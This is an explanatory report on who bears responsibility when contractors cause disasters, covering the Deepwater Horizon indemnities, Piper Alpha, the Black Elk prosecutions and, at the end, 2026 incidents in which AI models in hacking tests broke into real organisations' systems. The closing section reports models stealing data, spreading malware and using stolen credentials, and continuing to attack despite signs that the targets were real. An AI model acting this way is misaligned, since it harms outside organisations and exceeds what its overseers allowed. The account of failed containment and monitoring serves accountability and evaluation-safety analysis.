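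The severity of each contractor's fault mattered more than its percentage share. If Barbier had found Transocean or Halliburton grossly negligent, rather than negligent, BP could have sought to recover its own losses from that contractor. But Transocean's indemnity against outsiders' claims would have worked the same way whether its share of the fault was 10% or 50%.

BP (2012) welcomed the January ruling on Transocean as proof that contractors would be held accountable. Transocean would indeed have to pay its own penalties and any punitive damages, but BP had lost on compensation. The headline of Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012) gives an idea of how much was at stake.

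### The "responsible party"

A contract binds only the firms that sign it, so the public needs another way to know whom to sue. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, names a "responsible party" for each kind of spill. That party must pay for cleanup and damages even if no one proves it was at fault.

The responsible party for a ship is its owner or operator, and for an offshore well it is the company that holds the lease. A floating drilling rig is a vessel that can also serve as an offshore facility, and in February 2012 Barbier explained how both rules apply to it in a third *Order and Reasons* (2012). If oil escapes on or above the surface while the rig is drilling, the rig owner pays first, up to the limit for a tanker, and the leaseholders pay the rest. If it escapes under water, the leaseholders are responsible from the start. BP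 and Anadarko were therefore responsible parties for the Macondo spill.

Barbier found the division sensible because oil released under water probably came from the well, whereas oil on the surface may be the rig's own fuel. The Act also puts the greatest liability on those who profit most, and leaseholders can make enormous profits from a well. Leaseholders must pay cleanup costs without limit. The Act limits their liability for other damages to $75 million, unless the spill was caused by gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules, including one by a contractor. BP had waived the limit.

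The Act allows firms to indemnify one another, but an indemnity cannot remove a firm's liability to the government or to victims. In 2014 Barbier held that Transocean also owed governments their cleanup costs, under a separate provision covering the "operator" of an offshore facility. Transocean qualified because its crew could close the well without BP's approval, even though BP directed the work at Macondo. The indemnity then passed the cost to BP. If BP had gone bankrupt, the government could still have claimed from Transocean, and the indemnity would have been worthless.

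### Why Anadarko paid without being at fault

Anadarko owned 25% of the well. Its agreement with BP gave BP the exclusive right and duty to run operations and stated that BP was not under its partners' control. Barbier ruled in 2011 that Anadarko had not been negligent and that, even if it had access to information about the well, it had no duty to step in.

But the Clean Water Act imposes a civil penalty on any owner of a facility that spills a harmful quantity of oil, whether or not the owner was careless. Before this spill, the government had almost never brought such a claim against a co-owner that did not run the facility, according to *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015), an article by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The government wanted well over $1 billion from Anadarko, which argued for a nominal sum.

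In November 2015 Judge Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered Anadarko to pay a penalty of $159.5 million, or $50 for each of the 3.19 million barrels spilled. The maximum was about $3.5 billion. Barbier saw almost no reason to punish a company that had done nothing wrong, but he thought Anadarko should bear some of the cost of keeping the water clean because it was part of the enterprise that polluted the Gulf. He would have reduced the penalty further if a party unconnected to Anadarko had caused the spill.

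Anadarko warned that penalties like this would lead passive investors to interfere in drilling and make it less safe. Barbier doubted that this penalty was large enough to do that, but thought it might make investors choose operators more carefully. After the ruling, Anadarko again objected to "penalizing a non-operator for events beyond its control", according to Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*.

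The penalty was small compared with what Anadarko had already paid BP. Their agreement required partners to reimburse BP for a share of the spill's costs, unless BP had been grossly negligent. Anadarko at first refused to pay, claiming that BP had been grossly negligent. In October 2011 it settled for $4 billion, and in return BP promised to cover any further compensation claims against Anadarko, though not penalties or punitive damages. Three years later Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent, so Anadarko might have paid much less if it had held out.

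### What the companies paid

The table shows the main payments. The fourth column gives each company's share of the $6.75 billion in Clean Water Act civil penalties, for comparison with its share of the fault.

| Company | Fault share | Civil penalty | Share of penalties | Other main payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | $5.5 billion | 81.5% | $4 billion under a criminal plea; more than $28 billion on cleanup and claims by September 2014 |
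| Transocean | 30% | $1 billion | 14.8% | $400 million under a criminal plea |
| Halliburton | 3% | None | 0% | About $1.1 billion to claimants |
| Anadarko | None | $159.5 million | 2.4% | $4 billion to BP |
| MOEX | None | $90 million | 1.3% | About $1.1 billion to BP |
| Cameron | None | None | 0% | At least $50 million to settle claims |

MOEX's figure includes $20 million for environmental projects, which Barbier counted as equivalent to a penalty. BP's civil penalty was part of a wider settlement with federal, state and local governments worth about $20.8 billion. The table leaves out losses that companies absorbed, such as Transocean's rig.

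The contracts had their greatest effect on compensation. Suppose hotels and fishing businesses proved losses of $10 billion. If the bill were divided by fault, BP would owe $6.7 billion, Transocean $3 billion and Halliburton $300 million. Under the indemnities, BP would pay the whole $10 billion, less whatever it could recover from its partners in the lease.

Contracts could not shift civil penalties to another firm, and these penalties came closer to the fault shares than other payments did, though they still didn't match. BP's gross negligence raised the maximum penalty it faced per barrel, and its partners owed penalties simply because they were owners. The government did not seek a penalty from Halliburton, which neither owned nor operated the well or the rig.

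Timing explains some of the other differences. Transocean agreed to its civil penalty before the trial began. Halliburton announced its settlement two days before Barbier published the fault shares, when it could still have faced punitive damages that BP would not have had to cover. Cameron settled most of the claims against it and later won dismissal of the claims at trial. It then had to fight one of its insurers over $50 million of the settlement money, a dispute Barbier considered in *Order & Reasons* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). A company that settles early pays to avoid the risk of a worse result, so its payment is poor evidence of how much blame a court would have assigned it.

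Transocean also tried to use an old shipping law to limit what it owed. The law can cap an owner's liability at the value of the vessel after the accident, plus any freight due. For a rig on the seabed, that would have been tiny compared with the damage. The cap does not apply if the owner knew, or should have known, about the failings that caused the loss. Barbier refused to apply it because Transocean knew that its crews lacked training in sending gas overboard, and because he held the company itself responsible for the poor maintenance of the blowout preventer.

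### Piper Alpha: the contractors reimburse the operator

The Piper Alpha explosion killed 165 of the 226 people on the platform. Contractors had employed 134 of the dead, and the operator 31. The victims and their families settled their claims within a few years, but the companies and their insurers kept arguing over who should pay until February 2002, when the House of Lords, then the UK's highest civil court, decided *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Ltd* (2002). The case is also known as *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v British Telecommunications plc* (2002), after one of the contractors.

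Each contractor had promised to indemnify the operator for the death or injury of the contractor's own employees, unless the harm was solely the operator's fault. The operator's insurers had already paid the compensation and wanted the contractors to reimburse them, according to a report of the earlier Scottish appeal, the Court of Session's *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering* (1999). The House of Lords found the contractors liable to indemnify the operator, as Butler reported in *Double indemnity*, even though the operator was insured.

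Lord Bingham, one of the five judges, explained why the industry uses these promises. An injured worker may have claims against an employer, the operator and another contractor at once, and dividing the blame among them can take years. If each employer agrees in advance to compensate its own workers, the family can receive money before anyone settles who was to blame.

He contrasted this with nuclear power, another dangerous industry with many contractors. UK law makes a nuclear site's licence holder liable for radiation injuries, even if it was not negligent, and protects its contractors from such claims. The licence holder must carry insurance or other cover, and standard policies stop the insurer from suing the contractors. Offshore, the operator was answerable for almost any safety failure that killed or injured someone, but Parliament let it recover the cost by contract. A nuclear contractor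 gets by law much of the protection that Transocean had to negotiate.

### Certainty, insurance and care

Indemnities don't prevent litigation between business partners. The Piper Alpha dispute continued for more than 13 years after the explosion, BP and Transocean fought over their indemnities, and BP and Anadarko fought over how to share costs. The clauses did better at keeping victims out of these disputes. Every Piper Alpha claimant had settled long before the judges decided which company would bear the cost.

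The claim that firms need not insure the same risk twice is also only partly true. After Piper Alpha, the operator's insurers paid and then sought to recover the money from the contractors, so the contractors needed insurance too. Firms get the full saving only if their insurers give up the right to sue the other firms, as nuclear insurers do.

The more serious complaint is that a firm will take less care if somebody else pays for its mistakes. But Barbier cited a 2010 article in which Christopher Evans argues that when liability depends on who happens to get hurt, every firm has a reason to make the whole workplace safe. Evans also argues that firms can work together on safety rules without worrying that whoever wrote a rule will be blamed if it fails.

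This argument is more convincing for a rig owner than for a cementing company. Transocean had its crew and a very expensive rig on top of the well, so it stood to lose heavily from a blowout even with BP paying for the oil spill. Halliburton had promised to bear the loss of its own people and equipment, but it had far fewer of both there, and that loss was small compared with the harm bad cement could do. Most of such a firm's financial reason to be careful has to come from penalties, punitive damages and the loss of future customers.

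The Macondo blowout doesn't show whether indemnities cause carelessness. BP was reckless even though it had agreed to bear nearly the whole cost of a spill. Transocean's own crew and rig were at risk, but it still left a flat battery in the blowout preventer. Barbier's limits on the indemnity did leave Transocean liable for some penalties. Its civil penalty and criminal plea came to $1.4 billion, nearly 9% of the company's 2011 value.

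Another concern is that companies with more bargaining power can force indemnities on weaker ones. Louisiana's legislature banned certain indemnities in oil and gas contracts because it believed oil companies were doing this to contractors. That law did not apply to the Deepwater Horizon drilling contract, which came under maritime law, and in that case the oil company was the one trying to escape its indemnity. The concern fits Piper Alpha better. The contractors in that litigation included a catering company, which could have done very little to prevent an explosion on an oil platform. The operator was best placed to prevent the deaths, but once its contractors had reimbursed it under the indemnities, it would bear the compensation for only its own 31 employees among the 165 dead. It still had strong reasons to prevent a fire, because a fire could also destroy its platform, as this one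 did.

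## Offshore safety law: Piper Alpha, Black Elk and the reach of duties to contractors

After Piper Alpha, indemnities determined which companies paid for the deaths, but safety law had to establish which companies must prevent future disasters. The UK and the US both hold an offshore operator responsible for its contractors' work. The UK also gives contractors safety duties of their own. In the US, however, when prosecutors charged contractors under the offshore safety rules after an explosion killed three men in 2012, a federal appeals court held that those rules did not apply to them.

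### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One ran while the other was on standby. If both stopped, Piper Alpha and two neighbouring platforms would have to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, fitters from a contractor, Score (UK), had removed the pump's pressure relief valve for testing and covered the open pipe with a metal disc called a blind flange. They meant to put the valve back that day, but when it was ready, no lifting equipment was available to hoist it into place (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018). The disc stayed on, although nobody had tested it for leaks.

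At the change of shift, the outgoing workers told their replacements about the work on pump A but not about the valve. Nobody had recorded the valve's removal in the control room or maintenance logs either, according to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a safety bulletin for the chemical industry. The valve belonged in the module above the pump, so a worker beside the pump could not see that it was missing.

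At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They would have known that pump A was down for maintenance, but the work had not begun and the fault was minor. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, considers that it was not unreasonable to think of restarting pump A. They restarted it, and the platform exploded. The most likely cause was a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate past the loosely fitted disc over about thirty seconds. The disaster killed 167 men, including two from a rescue boat.

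### What the Cullen inquiry found

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. The government published his report in November 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament. Little physical evidence had survived and the platform's senior managers had all died, so Cullen could establish only the most probable cause.

His account centred on the permit to work, a written authorisation for one particular job. It lists the precautions that the people doing the job must take and the equipment that the control room must not use. Piper Alpha had two permits for work connected with pump A, and an operator could know about one but not the other. Workers often left out signatures and other important details. Some already knew that the handovers and log entries were poor.

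Score's fitters had left the pipe in a dangerous state, but they did not control what the next shift was told. The operator, Occidental, ran the permit system and the control room. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that Occidental had not trained people well enough to make the permits work. He also criticised its fire protection. Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control whenever divers were in the water, despite a recommendation to stop doing so. Even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads.

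Score could have prevented the leak by securing the disc properly. Occidental also had several chances to prevent it, and only Occidental could have fixed the sprinklers. The case is therefore a poor example of a contractor's mistake destroying an otherwise safe platform.

### The safety case and its duty holder

Cullen wanted each operator to work out the dangers on its own platform and convince the regulator that it had them under control, so he did not recommend a longer list of compulsory equipment and procedures. For example, according to Hansard, he recommended that operators show in a safety case that they had made adequate provision against the hazards from their pipelines. He did not call for an immediate rule requiring shut-off valves on seabed pipelines. He also thought it neither necessary nor practicable for the whole industry to use one standard permit system.

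Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every offshore installation in UK waters. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), an expert committee's review of US offshore safety, describes how the British system works. The duty holder identifies what could cause a major accident on that installation and explains how it will control each danger. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), challenges anything that looks weak or incomplete. A review can take several months and involve at least 12 specialists. If satisfied, HSE "accepts" the safety case rather than approving it, so that responsibility stays with the duty holder. Inspectors then visit to check that the duty holder is doing what the safety case says.

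The duty holder must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking any further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a new valve costs £2 million and would avert harm worth an expected £1.5 million. Under ALARP the company would probably have to fit it, because the cost does not grossly exceed the benefit. A regulator that only compared costs with benefits could not require it. In practice HSE seldom does this arithmetic, and usually treats a company that follows recognised good practice as having met the standard.

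Each installation in a project has one duty holder. For a production platform this is the operator, and for a mobile drilling rig it is the rig's owner, normally a contractor. If BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon to drill in British waters, Transocean, as the rig's owner, would have had to write its safety case, while BP would have kept its own legal duties for the well. Having a single duty holder makes it clear who must show that the whole installation is safe, though other employers on board also have duties under general health and safety law.

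### The 2013 EU directive

The EU adopted its offshore safety directive, Directive 2013/30/EU, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Article 3 requires member states to ensure that operators keep their duties under the directive even if contractors' acts or omissions led or contributed to a major accident.

This makes the operator's duties non-delegable. The contractor can still be responsible for breaking its own duties, and the two companies can still agree in their contract who will pay. A separate article makes the licence holder financially liable for preventing and repairing environmental damage from the operations, including when someone else carries them out on its behalf.

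### The firms on the Black Elk platform

US law also makes the company with the lease responsible for its contractors. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, the main federal law on offshore drilling, requires anyone holding a lease or permit to keep the workplace safe for its own employees and its contractors' employees. Contractors have no lease and need no formal federal approval to work on one. Traditionally, they answered only to the company that hired them (Cossa, 2016, *Liability of Owners, Contractors, and Non-Operators*).

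Black Elk Energy ran West Delta 32, a group of three connected platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. In September 2012 it stopped production for construction work, for which it relied on several other firms.

| Firm | Its part in the work |
|---|---|
| Black Elk Energy Offshore Operations | Held the lease, operated the platforms and commissioned the construction |
| Wood Group PSN | Supplied workers and the platform's "person in charge", Christopher Srubar; carried out safety inspections and issued permits for welding |
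| Grand Isle Shipyards | Supplied workers, including the crew that received the welding permit |
| Compass Engineering and Consulting | Drew up the construction plans; hired Don Moss, an independent contractor, to inspect and coordinate the work on site |

One of the jobs was to fit a valve to the unit that measured oil leaving the platform. The ready-made piping for it was missing, so a Black Elk manager decided to have it rebuilt. That meant welding a pipe that ran, in places, within 20 feet of an oil tank. On the morning of 16 November Wood Group issued the Grand Isle crew a permit for work that gives off sparks. An explosion later that morning killed three men and injured others.

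The cause was still in dispute when the case reached the appeals court. Prosecutors alleged that the contractors had not obtained proper written authorisation to weld that pipe, inspected the area or made the pipe and tanks safe. As on Piper Alpha, a permit was supposed to connect the people doing a job with the people who knew the dangers nearby. One contractor issued the permit, a second received it, and a third had hired the man coordinating the work.

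In 2015 the government indicted Black Elk, Wood Group, Grand Isle and three individuals: Moss, Srubar and Curtis Dantin. The law firm Liskow (2017) noted that the charges under the offshore safety rules were felonies carrying up to ten years in prison. Black Elk and Grand Isle also faced manslaughter charges, and all the defendants faced a charge of negligently polluting the Gulf.

### United States v. Moss

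The district court dismissed the safety-rule charges against the contractors, and the government appealed. In September 2017 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal. Judge Edith Jones wrote the opinion in *United States of America v. Don Moss* (2017).

Much of the case depended on whom the word "you" covered in the regulations. In 1999 the regulator had rewritten its rules in plain English, so that the welding rule began "You may not begin welding until" and then listed the precautions. The regulations defined "you" as the leaseholder, the designated operator and a few similar parties, but not contractors. During the rewrite, the regulator had rejected a proposal for a wider definition that could have included them.

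The government also relied on a rule that made the leaseholder, the operator and "the person actually performing the activity" jointly and severally responsible for complying. The prosecutors argued that the welding contractor was the person performing the welding. Jones gave two main answers. First, the rule appeared under a heading about leasehold obligations, so its purpose was to stop leaseholders escaping responsibility by hiring somebody else. Second, joint and several liability is a concept from civil law, under which a party may have to pay without being personally to blame, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof that each defendant was culpable.

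The second answer is stronger than the first. On Jones's reading, the words about the person performing the activity have almost no effect, because they give that person no duty that the government can enforce. When the regulator explained the rule in 1998, it emphasised that operators would answer for their contractors. But it also stated that everyone conducting lease activities for an operator "must also comply with our regulations", which fits the prosecutors' reading better.

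The contractors' best argument was that nobody had warned them they could be prosecuted. In more than 60 years, the only sign of a criminal case against a contractor under the Act was a newspaper report of a guilty plea in 1988. When the regulator issued new safety management rules in October 2010, it wrote that it "does not regulate contractors; we regulate operators". It then told companies at a workshop, in underlined capitals, that "you" in the rules did not include a contractor.

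The regulator's position changed in 2011, when the newly created Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) cited Transocean and Halliburton for violations at Macondo. BSEE's *Issuance of an Incident of Non Compliance (INC) to Contractors* (2012), an internal policy, came out three months before the Black Elk explosion. In it, BSEE instructed inspectors to consider the type of violation, the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much control the contractor had over the activity. It would cite contractors only for egregious conduct and would always cite the operator as well. But the policy covered civil penalties, and Jones did not think it gave fair warning of prison sentences.

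She also described how the new policy affected contractors, who had not set their prices to cover the risk of government penalties, could not insure against it, and had followed the operator's directions instead of studying the regulations themselves. These are good reasons not to punish contractors under a rule they could not have anticipated, but weaker reasons to oppose a clear rule announced in advance, because contractors could then raise their prices and learn the rule before starting work.

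Jones decided only that the existing regulations did not allow criminal penalties for contractors, and assumed without deciding that the Act itself might. The ruling left the manslaughter and pollution charges in place, so a US offshore contractor can still face prosecution when people die or oil spills. But BSEE has little power to make a contractor work safely before anything goes wrong.

### What the regulator has done since

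In a case brought by the contractor Island Operating, a federal court in Louisiana had already ruled that BSEE could not impose civil penalties on contractors. BSEE appealed but abandoned the appeal in December 2017. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that BSEE could still rewrite its regulations to include contractors and let the courts decide whether the Act permitted it.

The drafting would not be difficult, since the federal rules for offshore renewable energy already name contractors. But BSEE still described its main oil and gas regulations as applying generally to leaseholders, holders of operating rights and designated operators in a rule it proposed in February 2026. Its 2025 regulatory agenda included an update to the safety management rules, covering a newer industry standard, cybersecurity and audits.

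### Agreements, stop-work rights and ultimate authority

Since BSEE cannot enforce these rules against contractors, it has to influence them through the operator. It does this mainly by requiring operators to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a written programme for finding and controlling dangers. The US introduced this requirement in 2010 and expanded it in 2013. The operator is accountable for the safety of the whole facility, which includes making sure its contractors have safety policies that support its programme.

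Before a contractor starts work, it and the operator must agree in writing on the contractor's safety and environmental practices. Most operators have "bridging documents" that reconcile the two companies' procedures. For example, if the operator requires a supervisor to sign for any welding near a tank but the contractor's manual leaves the decision to the welder, the bridging document should require the supervisor's signature before welding starts. The operator must also check that the contractor's employees know how to do their jobs safely.

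The 2013 rule requires each operator to give everyone on the facility the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal if they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

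The operator's programme must identify the person with authority over the facility, and everyone on board must know who it is. If several facilities are working together, such as a drilling rig attached to a platform, one person must have authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, this person may take whatever action he or she judges most effective.

These rules address some of the failures at Macondo better than others. The captain of the Deepwater Horizon was unsure whether he could disconnect the rig, and making clear who had ultimate authority might have saved time. But a right to stop work in imminent danger would have added little, because Transocean's crew already had the right to stop work, and people are unlikely to use it when they think they are safe.

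| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator answer for contractors' work? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the regulator enforce safety duties against contractors directly? | Yes | Not under the current offshore oil and gas regulations |
| Main safety document | Safety case, which the regulator must accept before work begins | SEMS programme, which independent auditors check |
| Risk target | As low as reasonably practicable | Similar wording in the general rules since 2016, but not in the SEMS rules |
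| Typical inspection | Several days, with several specialists | A few hours to a day, mostly on equipment |

### Did the reforms work?

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that US offshore safety had improved since Macondo, but it could not measure by how much. It had too little consistent data from before and after the reforms to estimate the risk of another disaster, so it used its own judgement to rate the industry on 15 elements of managing major risks, such as hardware and workers' competence. It rated each element on a five-level scale of maturity and found most of the industry approaching the middle of the scale on most elements, a considerable improvement since 2010.

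Simpler measures can mislead. Injury rates had fallen for two decades, but they are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, senior managers were on board to congratulate the crew on its record of avoiding injuries. The number of production platforms in the Gulf also fell, from about 3,400 in 2010 to fewer than 1,700 at the start of 2022. Most of those removed were old shallow-water platforms that no longer made money. Having fewer platforms reduces the number of injuries and small spills regardless of what the regulator does.

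There has been no similar blowout since 2010, although Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* notes that ageing equipment has caused spills. That record is encouraging but weak evidence that safety has improved, because such disasters are rare. If the chance of one had stayed at 1 in 30 every year, the chance of no blowout in the 13 years from 2010 to 2023 would still have been (29/30)¹³, or about 64%.

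The evidence on SEMS is mixed. A third round of audits, ten years after Macondo, showed operators making progress, but some still treated the programme as paperwork. Operators of old shallow-water wells had twice as many deficiencies as deepwater operators. It remained unclear whether workers felt free to stop a job or report a danger. Several investigations had recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, but Congress had not provided it.

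Reporting has improved more among large companies than among small ones or individual workers. By July 2022, companies representing 92% of offshore production were voluntarily sharing incident data, but they were a small proportion of the companies working offshore. Workers rarely made reports directly. The data-sharing programme is modelled on a US aviation scheme that receives about 100,000 reports a year and gives people who report their own mistakes legal protection that offshore workers lack.

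The largest gap is still that BSEE can require a safety management programme only from operators, even though contractors perform 80 to 85% of the hours worked offshore, including most of the dangerous jobs. The committee agreed that operators should be fully responsible for safety, but still counted BSEE's lack of direct authority over contractors as an important weakness. It warned that the relationship between operators and contractors, which had failed at Macondo, "remains a concern".

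Holding the operator responsible works best if the operator can judge its contractors' work. That has become harder as oil companies have handed specialist jobs to contractors and lost the staff who understood them. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, reports that many oil companies, though not all, lack their own cementing experts. An operator without one can check that a contractor has a cement-testing procedure, but may not notice that the test results are bad.

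The National Commission had recommended a system like the North Sea's safety case, and so had the drilling contractors' trade association. Some analysts doubt that it would work in the US, where regulators rely on detailed rules and citations and BSEE has few specialists outside well engineering. But BSEE and its predecessor have used a similar process for deepwater production since 1995. By 2013 they had approved 1,271 plans for 410 projects, with one death and no significant spill. These figures cover only production systems, so they leave out exploration wells such as Macondo. Safety cases also don't guarantee safety, since Australia already required them when the Montara well blew out in 2009.

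After Macondo, the US Interior Department separated safety enforcement from the leasing of the seabed, so that the officials policing oil companies would not also be promoting drilling. In July 2026 it undid this reform, one of the main US ones, by merging the two bureaus again as the Marine Minerals Administration, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Senior lawmakers warned that the merger could weaken oversight, according to Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The National Academies committee had counted a regulator with a single focus on safety among the improvements since 2010, but it had also seen no compelling evidence that the old combined agency had overseen the industry improperly.

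## The 2026 AI testing incidents: three laboratories and one contractor

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. All three laboratories had used the same contractor, Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. The tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but they had one, and nobody had noticed. In September, Google confirmed that the same thing had happened with its model.

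The firms in these tests had no rule as clear as the one offshore, where an operator knows in advance that it will be held responsible for its contractors' work. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* found no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations and noted that the contracts between Irregular and the laboratories are not public. Most of the evidence about who did what comes from the firms' own statements.

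### Testing with the safeguards off

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how well it can hack, because that determines which safeguards it will need. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. To measure the model's full ability, the developer turns off the filters that normally block hacking, so the isolation of the test network has to protect everyone outside it. This is safe only if the testers contain the exercise, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

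### Who did what in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the model and a prompt telling it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular supplied the simulated network, whose machines could in fact reach the internet.

| | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where to look for the flag | Designed the scenario and chose the name of a fictional target company |
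| Test environment | Relied on Irregular's | Built it |
| Internet connection | Did not know it was open | Did not know it was open |
| Checks it could have made | Testing for internet access beforehand; reading more of the transcripts and network logs | The same |
| Monitoring | Generally an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards | Logs, in which it did not spot the intrusions |

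Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had got into real systems. These runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In four runs, the fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the fifth, the model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth, the model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

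The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach in its own tests. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It dated from January 2026, so at least some of Irregular's tests had been open to the internet six months before anyone noticed. An AI agent had done the first search, and staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Each of the seven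 runs had involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

### A misunderstanding or a mistake

Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and also called it a misconfiguration. The two words suggest different faults. If each firm thought the other would close the connection, both were at fault for not agreeing on who would do it. If Irregular knew that the tests had to be isolated but set them up wrongly, Irregular made the first mistake and Anthropic failed to catch it.

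Neither firm explained that summer what the misunderstanding had been. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described something closer to a plain mistake. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports Lahav saying that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that Irregular had fixed this the same day. Lahav also mentioned time pressure.

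Irregular's August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, blamed the clash of names on "human oversight", meaning that somebody had overlooked the real website. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also bound to be full of suspicious activity.

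This helps to explain why Irregular did not spot the intrusions in its logs, but it is a poor excuse for not testing the connection before starting, which would have been far easier than finding intrusions afterwards. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described keeping models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

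Anthropic could have made the same check. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", whereas BP had argued after Macondo that responsibility was shared. But Anthropic was referring only to the fixes, and it did not admit liability or promise to compensate anyone. It was following the custom of the "blameless" post-mortem, in which a company looks for causes without assigning fault.

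Anthropic also later found that it had played a larger part in causing the incidents than it first thought. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought the reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. When researchers re-ran parts of the malicious-software incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

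Irregular built the network, but Anthropic trained the model. If a model attacks real systems despite good evidence that they are real, some of the fault lies in its training, which a testing contractor cannot correct. Even so, Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### Four customers of one contractor

Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic and told its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. OpenAI's model had attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

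| Laboratory | When the incidents happened | Organisations affected | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Three in the first report; more in the January incident | 30 July; September for the January incident |
| OpenAI | No date given | The owner of one website | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | One | 5 August |
| Google | May | Three | 18 September |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these announcements look different when read together. One supplier had set up its tests wrongly, so the lesson is largely about managing suppliers. If four laboratories had independently lost control of four models, the main lesson would be about what the models can do.

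The laboratories are competitors and could not see one another's tests. Only Irregular worked with all four, so no other firm could have noticed the pattern. Using a single specialist also meant that one error could affect four of the largest model developers at once.

Meta blamed its contractor, with a Meta spokesperson saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless wrote to Meta on 7 August, questioning Meta's own containment, its monitoring, and how it decides to loosen a model's safeguards for a test. A US offshore regulator would similarly start with the operator, whichever contractor had made the mistake.

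### Irregular's disclosures

Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular later stated that it had told all the affected developers in late July, so by its own account it already knew about Google. A duty of confidentiality might explain its silence. But Irregular wrote in its August post-mortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", and Google did not comment until September.

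Irregular's post-mortem gave neither the number of incidents nor their dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also objected that Irregular had treated several break-ins as a single incident because they shared a cause. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario.

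It is also unclear who will pay. None of the firms told Martin whether the affected organisations were considering legal action. The laboratories and Irregular may have exchanged indemnities, as BP and its contractors did, but these would not bind the affected organisations, which had no contract with anyone in the tests. An organisation that won damages from Irregular alone would depend on a much smaller company than any of the laboratories to pay them. Investors valued Irregular at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery.

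### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the models could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Anthropic and OpenAI had also allowed AISI to switch off their filters.

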